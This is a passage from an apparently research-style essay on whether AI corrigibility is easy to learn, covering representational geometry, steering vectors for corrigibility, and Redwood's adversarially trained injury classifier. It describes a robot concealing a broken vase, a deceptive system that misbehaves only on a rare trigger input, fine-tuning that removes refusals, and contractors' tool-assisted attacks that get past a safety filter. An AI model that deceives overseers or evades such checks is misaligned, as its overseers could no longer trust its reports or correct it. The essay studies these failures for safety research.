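The bias term matters if deception is more varied than honesty. Suppose the honest accounts have a spread of only 6 and the deceptive ones still have a spread of 10. For a deceptive account, *B* is then −0.64, which cancels the signal when *m* = 1, so the learner mistakes half of all deceptive accounts for honest ones but makes almost no errors on the honest accounts. With four examples of each kind, its error rate on deceptive accounts falls to 0.8%, so developers who know about this problem can fix it with a few more examples. Sorscher and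 colleagues found a similar asymmetry between two flowers. Their classifier correctly identified 87% of prairie gentians but only 44% of plumbagos when distinguishing between the two.

The perceptron's limit depends on the example closest to the boundary, while this formula depends on averages over each class. A representation can therefore have a high signal-to-noise ratio even if a few deceptions lie among the honest accounts. The formula supports the claim that a network can learn the distinction from few examples, but it doesn't guarantee that the network will recognize a rare kind of deception far from the center of its class.

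### From pictures to language models

Sorscher and colleagues found that the few-example error rate in a deep network fell fairly steadily toward the final layers. In the early layers, the classes spread into many more dimensions and varied less along the line between their centers, while in the last few layers the centers moved apart. Object classes that were new to the network ended up with much the same geometry as the ones it had trained on. This is good evidence for the argument from pretraining, because the network's features also worked for distinctions it hadn't been trained to make.

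Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024) report a more direct measurement in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*. They randomly divided object classes into two groups and measured the widest margin with which a flat boundary could separate the groups. This margin grew about sevenfold between the pixels and the last feature layer, so training can create a much wider geometric margin than the input has.

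But dimension affects these two measures in opposite ways. High-dimensional classes are easier to learn from a few examples, while low-dimensional ones are easier to separate completely when there are many classes. Activations that are well arranged for one purpose may therefore be less well arranged for the other.

Researchers have only recently begun applying this theory to language models. *Neural Representational Geometry of Concepts in Large Language Models* used it to study how Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, represents categories of concepts, and found geometric properties that differ from those of vision networks. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), which tracks a related measure while a model reasons, still describes such applications as being at an early stage. To use the formula for corrigibility, someone would have to measure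 the distance, spread and dimension of corrigible and incorrigible behavior in a particular model. Incorrigible behavior can also look like corrigible behavior, as in a successful cover-up, whereas a coati and a numbat look different in nearly every picture.

### Do different networks arrive at the same features?

If pretraining produces features close to human concepts because the world or human language has that structure, different networks should learn similar representations. Huh and colleagues proposed something like this in 2024, calling it the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), by Gröger and colleagues, describes it as the hypothesis that networks' representations become more similar as the networks grow, even when they are trained on different kinds of data, which suggests that they are converging to a shared statistical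 model of reality.

Li and colleagues describe an experiment in which a rotation was enough to align the classes of an image network with word representations learned from text alone. The alignment also held for new objects, so a description in words could replace example pictures. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but also notes that different measures of similarity give inconsistent results.

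Gröger and colleagues argue that much of the apparent trend comes from how researchers compute the scores. Larger models, and searches over many pairs of layers, can produce higher similarity scores by chance. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by comparing the scores with those for randomly shuffled data. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that measures of overall similarity then largely stopped rising with model size. Measures of whether two models give an item the same nearest neighbors kept rising, but the models did not come to agree on how far away those neighbors were.

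This difference matters because a margin is a distance. Two models might both represent a confession about a vase as most similar to a confession about a broken window, yet differ greatly in how far they place those confessions from the nearest lie.

The correction is disputed. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that the trend in overall similarity may have disappeared because of how Gröger and colleagues handled the maximum score over many layers, and it treats global convergence as an open question.

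Even if models converge, they may do so in a part of the computation that has little effect on their behavior. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) studied language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that they were similar mainly in the layers that process the input, before the model settles on an answer. They were most similar on hard problems, where they reasoned badly. On one common measure of similarity, networks with random weights scored 0.864 and trained ones 0.612, so much of the resemblance comes from their shared design.

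*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to the further inference that similar representations reflect a single underlying reality, since networks can also share accidental correlations. The argument about margins doesn't depend on that inference, but it does require models to share the concepts that people use to judge whether someone is informed and in control. Two models could have similar representations that both differ from people's.

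Comparisons between brains and artificial networks suggest that similar performance can come from different geometry. St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2024), in *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*, applied the few-example theory to brain scans of people looking at pictures. Some regions of the visual cortex allowed more accurate classification because the centers of the classes were farther apart, whereas in most layers of the networks higher accuracy came from more dimensions. Sorscher and colleagues also found a difference in macaques, where dimension fell and then rose along the visual pathway but rose and then fell in the networks. These results concern vision, where the right answer is rarely in doubt, but they give a reason not to assume that a model whose verdicts on familiar stories match people's would extend the concept to new cases as a person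 would.

### A direction for corrigibility

In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) looked for corrigibility directly in a language model's activations. They used multiple-choice questions from an Anthropic data set, one of which asks whether the model would consent to people changing it to speak in more slang. They appended the letter of the corrigible answer to one copy of each question and the letter of the incorrigible answer to another, then recorded the activations at each letter. They averaged the difference between the two over many pairs to get a list of numbers called a steering vector, which points from the center of the incorrigible answers to the center of the corrigible ones.

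They then added the vector to the model's activations or subtracted it while the model answered 50 new questions. The table shows the average probability that Llama 2 13B Chat gave to the corrigible answer, with and without a system prompt (an instruction that developers place before the conversation).

| System prompt | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 57% | 83% |
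| Encourages corrigibility | 54% | 79% | 93% |
| Discourages corrigibility | 32% | 53% | 59% |

Adding the vector also affected a smaller Llama 2 model's free-form answers. GPT-4 rated their corrigibility on a ten-point scale, and the average rose from 2.8 to 4.7. Further training on the corrigible answers, without the vector, raised the average to 6.5, and combining the two raised it to 7.3.

Another of their findings supports the argument from pretraining. They computed steering vectors for their set of behaviors in a version of Llama 2 that had only been pretrained, then added them to the chat version. The vectors still had a considerable effect, especially in layers 10 to 15, so later instruction training seems to have used directions that already existed.

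But the questions test a mild form of corrigibility. A model that refuses to speak in slang does so openly, so people still know what it is doing. The pairs contain nothing like the elaborate cover-up, so the vector points toward consenting to be changed and may have little to do with keeping people informed.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) repeated the method on 40 data sets and two models in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. The corrigibility questions were among the easier ones to steer, with most of the effects clustered around the median. However, the vector worked better when the corrigible answer was option B, even though the researchers had balanced the letters when they computed it. Part of what looks like a direction for corrigibility may therefore depend on the format of the questions. Across the data sets, vectors also tended to work less well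 when the researchers changed the prompt, and they carried over best when the model already behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a problem for using a vector to produce behavior the model doesn't normally show.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested steering on 36 data sets with a Llama 2 model and found that it moved about a third of all answers in the wrong direction (3% to 50% in individual data sets). Steering was more reliable when the two classes were far apart relative to their spread along the line between their centers. They measured this separation with an index called *d*′, the distance between the centers divided by the standard deviation along that line. With unlimited examples, the ratio in Sorscher and colleagues' formula is exactly half of *d*′. In the last row of the earlier table,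 the centers are 8 apart and the standard deviation along the line is 2, so *d*′ is 4 and the ratio is 2. Developers can therefore use the same activations to compute how well the nearest-center rule should work and whether steering is likely to be reliable.

### Readable, far apart and in use

Three findings about a representation are easy to confuse: that a probe (a small classifier trained on a network's activations) can distinguish two classes, that the classes lie far apart relative to their spread, and that the network's behavior depends on the distinction.

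A probe can tell two groups apart accurately even when their centers are close together. Suppose the centers of the honest and deceptive accounts are only 1 apart, and each class again has a spread of 10 in 25 dimensions, but the standard deviation along the line between the centers is only 0.1. A probe that has found this line will almost never be wrong. The nearest-center rule will be wrong 49% of the time with one example of each kind, and it needs about 7,600 examples of each to reduce its error rate to 2.3%. Activations for the server scripts might follow this pattern, with most of the variation reflecting what a script does and a small, consistent part reflecting the monitor flag. An accurate probe that needed thousands of labels is therefore not evidence that a few labels would be enough.

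A linear probe's accuracy on the examples it was trained on can also be misleading. In a layer with 4,096 activations, a probe can usually fit any labels, even random ones, on a few hundred examples, so only its accuracy on new examples is evidence that the layer separates the two groups.

Even when two groups are far apart in a model's activations and the difference can be read from them, it may not govern what the model does. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) show this in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* for harmful requests, which chat models learn to refuse. They recorded activations in three models at the end of the user's request and at the end of the fixed markers that follow it, just before the reply. They then examined the cases where a model accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one.

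At the end of the request, the activations grouped mainly by harmfulness. Harmful requests that the model went on to accept were, on average, closer to the harmful requests it refused than to the harmless ones. At the end of the markers, the activations grouped by whether the model was about to refuse, and the accepted harmful requests were closer to the harmless ones. Removing the markers lowered Llama 3's refusal rate on harmful requests from 96% to 59%.

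Zhao and colleagues computed one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal by subtracting centers, as Panickssery and colleagues had done. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity of the two directions was only about 0.1. Adding either direction could make Llama 3 refuse harmless requests, up to 94% of the time with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction. To compare the directions' effects further, the researchers added a question to each request, asking the model to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether the request could cause harm. A model that treats a harmless request as harmful should switch from "No" to "Certainly". The harmfulness direction caused this switch, but the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". This suggests that the refusal direction changes whether the model refuses a request without changing its assessment of the request.

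Further training can widen the gap between how a model classifies a request and how it responds. The researchers trained a model on 50 to 400 examples in which it complied with harmful requests. It began to accept new harmful requests, but its activations at the end of those requests still grouped them with the harmful ones, almost exactly as before. By analogy, a robot could represent the message "everything is in its place" as misleading and send it anyway. A developer who checked only the robot's representations would find misleading messages still kept apart from the others and would miss the change in behavior.

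Adding the harmfulness direction caused refusals, so harmfulness had some influence on refusal. That influence was strong in Llama 3 and much weaker in Llama 2 and Qwen2. If a few hundred examples can disconnect behavior from a feature the model already has, a similar number might connect them, which would support the argument. Zhao and colleagues didn't test this.

They also built a detector from the activations of only 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. It assigns a new request to the group whose center is more similar, much like the rule that Sorscher and colleagues used for pictures. The detector often matched or beat a separate model trained to detect unsafe requests. But on harmful requests that the model being tested had accepted, it was right 94% of the time for Llama 2, 59% for Llama 3 and 55% for Qwen2. Random guessing would be right half the time, so for Llama 3 and Qwen2 the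 representation gave little help with the requests that the models had wrongly accepted.

Other attempts to improve a model's behavior using a distinction that can be read from its activations have failed. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used a probe that could predict, before a model answered, whether its answer would be correct. The paper then tested seven ways of choosing a direction to add to the activations, including using the probe's own direction. The outputs changed, but none of the seven consistently improved the model's accuracy on new questions. One raised the reward during training but did no better than a random direction of the same size on 12 new tasks. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for errors on medical questions.

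More recent steering work comes closer to corrigibility. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) applies steering to a small model's responses to being shut down, and *Room to Reconsider* (2026) studies what models do when a user disputes their answer. A model should change its answer only if it was wrong. The second study computed a direction from cases where a model kept a right answer and cases where it gave one up. Adding this direction to Qwen3-4B made the model more stubborn in general, so it abandoned fewer right answers but also corrected fewer wrong ones. Two variations on the direction had the same effect. In another model, OLMo-2 7B, the direction had no more effect than a random one.

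The researchers also tried steering only when a probe predicted that the first answer was right. Given one right and one wrong answer, the probe ranked the right one higher 81% of the time. But this steering raised overall accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points in Qwen3-4B and 1.0 in Qwen3-8B. Accepting a user's correction is only a small part of corrigibility, but it involves a similar difficulty, because the system has to yield to people trying to correct it but not to everyone who pressures it. In these models, a probe could partly predict when yielding was appropriate, but the researchers found no steering direction that made the models yield only then.

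## Where training places the boundary between the two groups

Even if honest and deceptive accounts lie far apart in a network's activations, and a few correct labels are enough to separate them, training still has to put the boundary somewhere in the gap. In the broken vase example, we can score each response by how much effort the robot puts into concealment: 0 for confession, 1 for clearing up in silence, 2 for the weak cover-up and 3 for the elaborate one. If the labeled examples contain only confessions and elaborate cover-ups, any threshold between 0 and 3 classifies them all correctly. A threshold of 0.5 rejects clearing up in silence, while a threshold of 2.5 accepts even the weak cover-up, in which the robot hides the shards and denies everything.

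Learning should be quick when many separators fit the labels, but the more that fit, the less the labels determine how behavior in the gap is classified. This is harmless as long as no behavior falls in the gap, but new situations or a search for highly rated actions can produce behavior unlike anything in the training data.

Separators can also differ in which features they use. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) notes that when the input has more dimensions than there are examples, infinitely many directions label the training data correctly, but only some work well on new data. A probe trained on a few hundred accounts usually has fewer examples than input dimensions. How it classifies accounts in the gap then depends on the training procedure's implicit bias, its tendency to produce one kind of separator when many fit equally well.

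### The separator that gradient descent picks

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that, for linear classifiers, gradient descent with the standard logistic loss converges to the direction of the maximum-margin separator, the flat boundary with the largest geometric margin.

An example at distance *m* from the boundary has a loss of roughly *e*^(−*m*‖*w*‖), which never reaches zero. The weights therefore grow without limit while their direction settles, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. Once ‖*w*‖ reaches 200, an example 0.05 from the boundary has a loss of *e*^(−10), about 22,000 times the *e*^(−20) loss of an example 0.1 away. Training then responds almost entirely to the nearest examples and turns the boundary away from them.

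According to *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018), neither the starting point nor the step size changes the final direction. But Soudry and colleagues found that the direction converges very slowly, only logarithmically in the loss, so reducing the loss from 0.001 to 0.000001 roughly halves the remaining error. This may explain why it helps to keep training long after a classifier gets every training example right.

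Suppose a linear classifier receives two features of a robot's damage report. The accuracy feature is the number of breakages reported minus the number that happened, so it is 0 for an honest report and −1 for one that leaves out a broken vase. The length feature is 0.05 for honest reports, which are slightly longer in the training data, and −0.05 for dishonest ones. The two groups differ by 1 in accuracy and 0.1 in length. A boundary that uses only length has a margin of 0.05, while the maximum-margin boundary relies mostly on accuracy and has a margin of just over 0.5.

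Now a robot hides a breakage in a long report. The report has an accuracy of −1 and a length of 0.05. The boundary based on length accepts it, but the maximum-margin boundary rejects it. Here the implicit bias of gradient descent supports the argument from a wide margin, because training puts the boundary in the wider gap.

The choice of units can reverse this. If developers measure length in units 20 times smaller, the gap in length grows from 0.1 to 2. The maximum-margin boundary then depends more on length than on accuracy, and the long dishonest report falls on the accepted side. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* also analyzes procedures that measure the size of a training step differently, and these favor wide margins under correspondingly different measures of distance.

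### A wide margin in the weights but a narrow one in the input

A related theorem covers many deep networks. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, summarize it as follows. Once a network of this kind gets every training example right, gradient descent with very small steps moves toward a solution of a particular problem: find the smallest weights that give every example an output of at least 1 on the correct side. (Strictly, it approaches a point that meets the first-order conditions for a solution, which may not be the best one.)

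For a linear classifier, small weights mean that the output changes slowly as the input moves, so the boundary is far away. In a deep network, small weights don't guarantee a distant boundary. *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) mentions experiments by Lyu and Li on small image collections, in which the output margin, adjusted for the size of the weights, kept growing after the networks had stopped making training errors. That growth doesn't establish that the boundary moved away from the images.

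Vardi and colleagues prove that training can leave the boundary close to the examples even when a boundary much farther away exists. They consider two-layer networks and examples that are nearly at right angles to one another in a space of *d* dimensions, each with a length of √*d*. They construct a network with one neuron for each example, whose boundary is far from every example. If *d* is 10,000, each example has a length of 100, and if the examples are exactly at right angles, no change shorter than about 25 flips the network's answer.

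Gradient descent instead produces networks whose answer can be flipped by some change to the input no larger than a fixed multiple of √(*d*/*m*), where *m* is the number of examples. With 3,300 examples, √(*d*/*m*) is about 1.7, which is also the distance from each example to the best flat boundary. So a network that could have curved its boundary around the examples does little better than a linear classifier.

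A single change, added to the examples of one class and subtracted from those of the other, makes the network misclassify all of them. The change depends only on the training data, so it works on any two-layer network that gradient descent might produce from that data. If honest and deceptive reports behaved like this, one small adjustment would make the classifier label every deceptive report as honest.

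The theorem requires fewer examples than dimensions, though an extension allows more if only a few examples lie exactly at the margin. In experiments, Vardi and colleagues found that the same small change also flipped the classification of almost all examples in data sets much larger than the number of dimensions. The theorem does not cover networks with more than two layers. Developers who train a linear classifier on the fixed activations of a pretrained network can rely on Soudry and colleagues' result, but it guarantees a wide margin only in those activations.

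### Gaps that trained networks leave unused

Real images from different classes are also separated by wide gaps. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured the distance between pictures from different classes in four image collections, defined as the largest difference in any single pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. The table compares the smallest gap in each training set with the size of the changes that researchers typically use to attack networks.

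| Image collection | Typical attack | Smallest gap between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 |

A boundary halfway across the smallest gap in CIFAR-10 would be 0.106 from the nearest pictures, more than three times the size of a typical attack. Yang and colleagues proved that a classifier with such a boundary exists. It measures the distance from a new picture to each class and chooses the closest. Yet carefully chosen changes of the size in the middle column regularly fool ordinary networks, so these networks' boundaries pass much closer to the pictures than necessary.

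The figures for the last two collections leave out a few duplicated or very noisy pictures. SVHN contains one picture twice with different labels, which alone would reduce the smallest gap to zero.

Yang and colleagues also tested training methods that make the output change more slowly around each example. These methods produced the most robust networks, but those networks did much better on training pictures than on new ones. Dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training, narrowed this gap. The researchers concluded that the fault lies with current training methods, not the data.

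*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) suggests that better methods would also need more examples. It describes a family of tasks in which the sign of one coordinate always gives the correct label, so a learner can easily find a linear classifier that makes no errors on new data. Each task also has a classifier that makes no errors even under attack, but learning it takes more data. So a small number of examples may be enough for perfect accuracy in ordinary cases and still leave the boundary where an attack can cause errors.

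Even extensive testing may not reveal a misplaced boundary. Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell apart points on two spheres with the same center and radii of 1 and 1.3. A spherical boundary with a radius of 1.15 would separate them perfectly. After a million training examples, the network made no errors on 10 million new points. But its boundary was a stretched ball that, along most of its axes, passed inside the inner sphere or outside the outer one. The network therefore misclassified some points on both spheres, though they were too rare for random sampling to find.

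### Simple features before wide ones

In the two-feature example, a flat boundary could use the wider gap, which is in accuracy. Suppose some robots also invent a breakage, perhaps to explain missing money. Their reports have an accuracy of +1 and, like the other dishonest reports, a length of −0.05. Honest reports, with an accuracy of 0, now lie between the two kinds of dishonest report. Separating them by accuracy therefore takes two thresholds, at −0.5 and 0.5, which give a margin of 0.5. The best flat boundary now uses length alone and has a margin of only 0.05.

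A neural network can represent either boundary. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Harshay Shah and colleagues tested which one networks learn from data of this kind. They judged how simple a feature is by the boundary needed to separate the classes with it. In one of their data sets, a straight boundary in the simple feature separates the classes perfectly. A boundary of four straight pieces in the complex feature also separates them perfectly, and with a larger margin. The networks used only the simple feature. Shah and colleagues also built a data set that paired MNIST digits, as the simple feature, with CIFAR-10 photographs, as the complex one.

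A network like this would learn to judge reports by their length. It would make no errors in training, then accept the long report that hides a breakage, even though the wide gap in accuracy was present in the input throughout.

*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) proves a version of this for networks with one hidden layer. When a flat boundary separates the data, the network depends mainly on the direction at right angles to that boundary, even if the data also contain any number of more complex features that would make the classifier much more robust. The researchers also offer a partial remedy. They train another model on the features that earlier models did not use, then combine the models. The combination resisted random noise significantly better. In the example, a second classifier that could not use length would have to learn accuracy.

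No flat boundary separates the groups when honesty depends on whether a report agrees with the facts, as in the earlier example of the vase and the report. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024) study data with this pattern in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*. They prove that a network's bias toward simple features strengthens late in training, and suggest that features learned midway through training may work better on new kinds of data. Their image experiments support this. Longer training brings a linear classifier's boundary closer to the widest-margin boundary, but it may make a network rely more on simple features.

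More data can move a network to the complex feature, but only if the simple feature gets some labels wrong. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) compares a learner to someone who wants the shortest description of the data, including both the rule and its exceptions. A complex rule gives a shorter description only if it saves more on exceptions than it adds in length. Suppose the accuracy rule takes 200 bits more to describe than the length rule, and the length rule mislabels about 1% of reports. Recording those exceptions takes about 0.08 bits per report, so the accuracy rule gives the shorter description after about 2,500 reports. If developers add enough long dishonest reports to raise the length rule's error rate to 10%, that number falls to about 430. If length predicts every label in the training data, the accuracy rule never gives the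 shorter description, however many reports developers collect.

Marty and colleagues found that networks followed this sequence on a partly artificial benchmark. They also found that more data is sometimes harmful, because it can lead a network to use complex but unreliable cues. The most useful examples for teaching corrigibility are therefore those where the intended distinction and its easy substitutes give different answers, such as a short, honest report or a polite, deceptive one. Developers have to think of the substitutes before they can collect such examples.

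### Whether bad ratings block the way

The badly rated behavior between the two groups might also help by acting as a barrier, because gradient descent changes a network in small steps. If the robot starts out confessing, every small step toward concealment lowers its rating, so training might never reach the elaborate cover-up on the other side. Christiano mentioned this hope in his 2022 comment but did not think it works robustly. One commenter replied that gradient descent on random batches of data may work so well because it is good at jumping over such barriers.

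Whether there is a barrier depends on what each small training step changes. If one number in the network sets the robot's effort at concealment, the ratings are 8, 5, 2 and 10 as effort rises, and every small increase from confession lowers the rating. But networks that choose among responses usually assign each one a probability. If the robot carries out the elaborate cover-up with probability *p* and otherwise confesses, its average rating is 8 + 2*p*, which rises with *p*. Training then shifts probability directly from confession to the elaborate cover-up, without the robot trying the weak cover-up.

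The owner is protected in this case because the robot rarely tries the elaborate cover-up. Suppose training follows the gradient of the average rating, adjusts one score for each response, and converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax. The cover-up's probability, *p*, then grows at first at a rate proportional to *p*². A cover-up that starts with a probability of one in a million therefore takes about 10,000 times as long to become common as one that starts at one in a hundred.

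The barrier is more effective if the robot has to learn how to deceive. Its first attempts at an elaborate cover-up will probably fail and be rated the same as a weak one, which lowers *p*. But a system that has already learned from human writing how people conceal things may succeed on its first attempt.

The commenter thought Christiano must mean something more like a penalty that grows as an action gets closer to the elaborate cover-up, so that there is nothing to jump over. In the vase example, the ratings might be 8, 5, 2 and −1. But to apply the penalty, someone would have to detect the same deception that fools the owner.

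### Slack in testing and verification

Developers can also move the boundary on purpose. In the vase example, a threshold of 0.5 rejects silence along with both cover-ups, but the robot loses little because it can always confess. Slack is the room to move a boundary toward caution without losing useful behavior.

In 2018, Christiano discussed slack while considering how to prevent AI systems from failing catastrophically, even in rare or unfamiliar situations. He distinguished benign failures, in which the system doesn't know how to handle a situation and performs badly, from malign failures, in which it remains competent but uses its intelligence for an unintended goal. He thought eliminating every benign failure was neither necessary nor possible, but he had some hope of avoiding all the malign ones.

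The distinction between malign and benign failures doesn't hold for a system that predicts what its overseer wants and then searches for the strategy that best satisfies the prediction. If the prediction is even slightly wrong, the strategy the system finds works against her. A robot that breaks her vase needs to know her taste exactly to choose the perfect replacement, but not to tell her about the accident and wait for instructions. Christiano therefore hoped that aiming for corrigible instead of optimal behavior would sharpen this distinction, though he called the hope highly speculative.

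Christiano considered three techniques that might use the sharper line. The first is adversarial training, in which a person or another model searches for inputs that make the system fail, and developers then train the system on them. Its main weakness is that the search may miss failures. He imagined that finding the *N*th failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. A year of searching would then find about 24 failures, and searching a thousand times as long would find only about ten more.

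Verification, the second technique, aims to prove that no input leads to bad behavior. Slack helps because such proofs usually rely on loose estimates. Suppose a classifier's true margin is 1, but the estimates are so loose that developers can only prove a margin of 0.01. That is still enough if they need a margin of 0.005. Christiano thought verification was not clearly hopeless if developers only want to certify an easy property that the model satisfies with slack.

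Transparency, the third technique, means looking inside the model for signs that it would fail badly under other conditions. Christiano argued that a malign failure requires intelligence, and that training makes a part of the model intelligent only if that part does something during training. Developers might therefore find the computation that would cause such a failure by examining the model as it processes its training data.

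Rohin Shah doubted that any of these techniques could provide guarantees. In adversarial training, the developers have to find every way the system could fail, because a single missed failure could be catastrophic. He thought they might manage this with enough extra information, but it would be very hard to know that they had. Verification requires a specification, and people cannot write down a good specification of what they want. They could use a slow, trusted model instead, but they would have to query it far more often for verification than for training, and the difference would grow with the complexity of the environment.

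Christiano answered that this isn't true in general. If the property is easy to satisfy, for instance because some model near any given model has it, and the task takes almost all of the model's capacity, verification might not take many more resources. Shah agreed that his point was not always true and therefore not a clear obstacle. He had also read the argument about transparency as assuming that AI systems do not generalize well beyond their training data. Christiano said he had not meant to assume this, and Shah accepted the clarification. The exchange left verification possible in principle, but neither offered evidence that corrigibility is easy to satisfy in this sense.

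Evan Hubinger developed the first technique further in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. He asks only for acceptable behavior, which leaves a lot of slack because honest mistakes and doing nothing interesting are both acceptable. However, some inputs are impossible to produce during training. A deceptive system could wait until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody has yet factored, and misbehave only then. Hubinger's adversary therefore only has to describe the input, for example as "an input that contains the factors", and an overseer estimates how likely the system is to behave unacceptably on such an input.

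This plan assumes a gap between corrigible and incorrigible behavior. Hubinger needs acceptability to be "a bright enough line" for a model to learn to distinguish acceptable actions from unacceptable ones. He also calculates how little ordinary testing can guarantee. If a system behaves acceptably in a million tests, we considered every failure rate equally likely beforehand, and use resembles testing exactly, then the chance of at least one failure is about 1% over the next 10,000 uses and 50% over the next million.

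### Redwood's injury classifier

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, tried adversarial training and a cautious boundary on a real task. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes the experiment, which Christiano had proposed. A language model received three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth. A classifier had to reject any continuation that introduced an injury to a character. If the classifier accepted such a continuation, the researchers counted it as a catastrophe.

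The researchers first trained the classifier, a network with 304 million parameters, on about 166,000 labeled examples from fan fiction. They counted an example as injurious if a labeler was unsure about it. They then ran three rounds of attacks. In the first, contractors wrote injurious examples by hand that got past the classifier. In the second, another language model paraphrased these examples. In the third, contractors rewrote examples with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier and suggested replacements that would lower its estimate of injury. After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on data that included the successful attacks.

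The classifier scored each continuation between 0 and 1 for how likely it was to be injurious. An ordinary classifier rejects anything above 0.5. Ziegler and colleagues looked for the lowest threshold that would not noticeably reduce the quality of the stories, and settled on about 0.0017 to 0.0021. They could set it this low because the language model could generate another continuation whenever the filter rejected one. The filter rejected 50% to 60% of proposals, so the model needed a little over two attempts on average for each accepted continuation. People comparing filtered continuations with unfiltered ones preferred the filtered ones 49.2% to 49.6% of the time.

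Each version of the classifier missed two or three of the 2,447 injurious examples in a set of about 100,000 new examples from the same source. The version without adversarial training and the final version each missed two, so almost all of this reliability came from the cautious threshold, and adversarial training made no measurable difference. The test was too small to detect a moderate improvement, because two misses are consistent with a true miss rate anywhere between about 0.01% and 0.3%.

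Adversarial training had a clearer effect on deliberate attacks. The table shows the average time contractors needed to find an injurious example that fooled the classifier.

| Method | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Redwood estimates that finding one failure of the original classifier would cost about $10,000 by labeling random examples, but about $8 with a contractor using the tool. Most of the saving comes from searching deliberately rather than from the tool, since contractors without it needed only seven minutes more. A low failure rate on random examples therefore doesn't reliably predict how well a classifier will perform when something searches for its errors.

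The final classifier resisted most attacks aimed at earlier versions. The attacks that fooled it worked almost as well on those versions, so its remaining weaknesses were mostly ones that training had not removed. Successful attacks also became somewhat less blatant. One that fooled the original classifier made clear that a character had lost a hand, while one that fooled the final version only implied that a character's father had died earlier. However, researchers using the tool themselves found more direct injuries than the contractors had.

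Redwood first presented these results favorably. In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, which Daniel Ziegler posted in 2022, the team regretted the tone of that announcement and wrote that it had fallen well short of its goal, a system that never produced an injurious continuation as far as anyone could tell. Random sampling and deliberate search both still found failures. In one example, which took about 40 minutes to find, a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave this a 0.10% chance of being injurious, low enough to pass even the cautious threshold.

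Few people would hesitate to label that example as an injury. A violent death and a harmless sentence are conceptually far apart, yet the classifier, trained on more than 160,000 labeled examples, still put this death on the safe side of its boundary. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.002 also helped less than the size of the change suggests. The lower threshold rejects text that the classifier scores as even slightly likely to describe an injury, but it doesn't catch injuries that the classifier confidently scores as harmless.

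The team offered several explanations. The network was too small to learn much from about 6,000 adversarial examples. At an ordinary threshold of 0.5, it still classified more than 99% of the held-out tool-assisted examples as harmless, although most such examples were injurious. The contractors were told to get the score as low as possible while keeping the text injurious, so they mostly wrote borderline cases, and the classifier got little training on blatant ones. The team also suspected that the classifier had learned to rate text in the attacks' telltale style as more likely to be injurious, without becoming more robust elsewhere. They thought updating it much more often would have forced the contractors to find new tactics.

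A reader then gave the example of the exploding eyes to GPT-3, a much larger model. GPT-3 failed to identify the violence when asked directly, but succeeded when told to go through the text step by step. Someone on Redwood's side replied that a different model can be expected to catch a failure found by attacking the original model, and that what matters is how easily someone could find a new failure by attacking the larger one. The exchange suggests that some of the errors came from limited ability, but it doesn't show how easy it would be to find new failures in the larger model.

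The team's suggestion most relevant to corrigibility was to change the task so that only a competent system could cause a catastrophe. A weak classifier can miss an injury because the sentence is too hard for it. A robot can't carry out an elaborate cover-up through that kind of incompetence, because it has to buy the right vase and keep its story consistent. The researchers expected such failures to be easier to avoid, since a system able to cause them should also be able to learn not to. The injury experiment didn't test this idea, which is close to Christiano's distinction between malign and benign failures.

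The experiment also didn't test what happens when failures are hard to recognize. Ziegler and colleagues assumed that during training someone could reliably tell whether any example contained a catastrophe, and contractors can usually tell whether a character gets hurt.

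## What tests on language models show, and whether the separation holds in new situations

If the four premises held, developers could train a language model further on a small set of corrigible examples, a process called fine-tuning, and the model would keep people informed and in control even in situations the examples never covered. A few wrong labels would do little harm. Some experiments come close to testing this prediction, either by using small data sets to change a model's general behavior or by measuring whether models let people shut them down.

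### Small data sets that change general behavior

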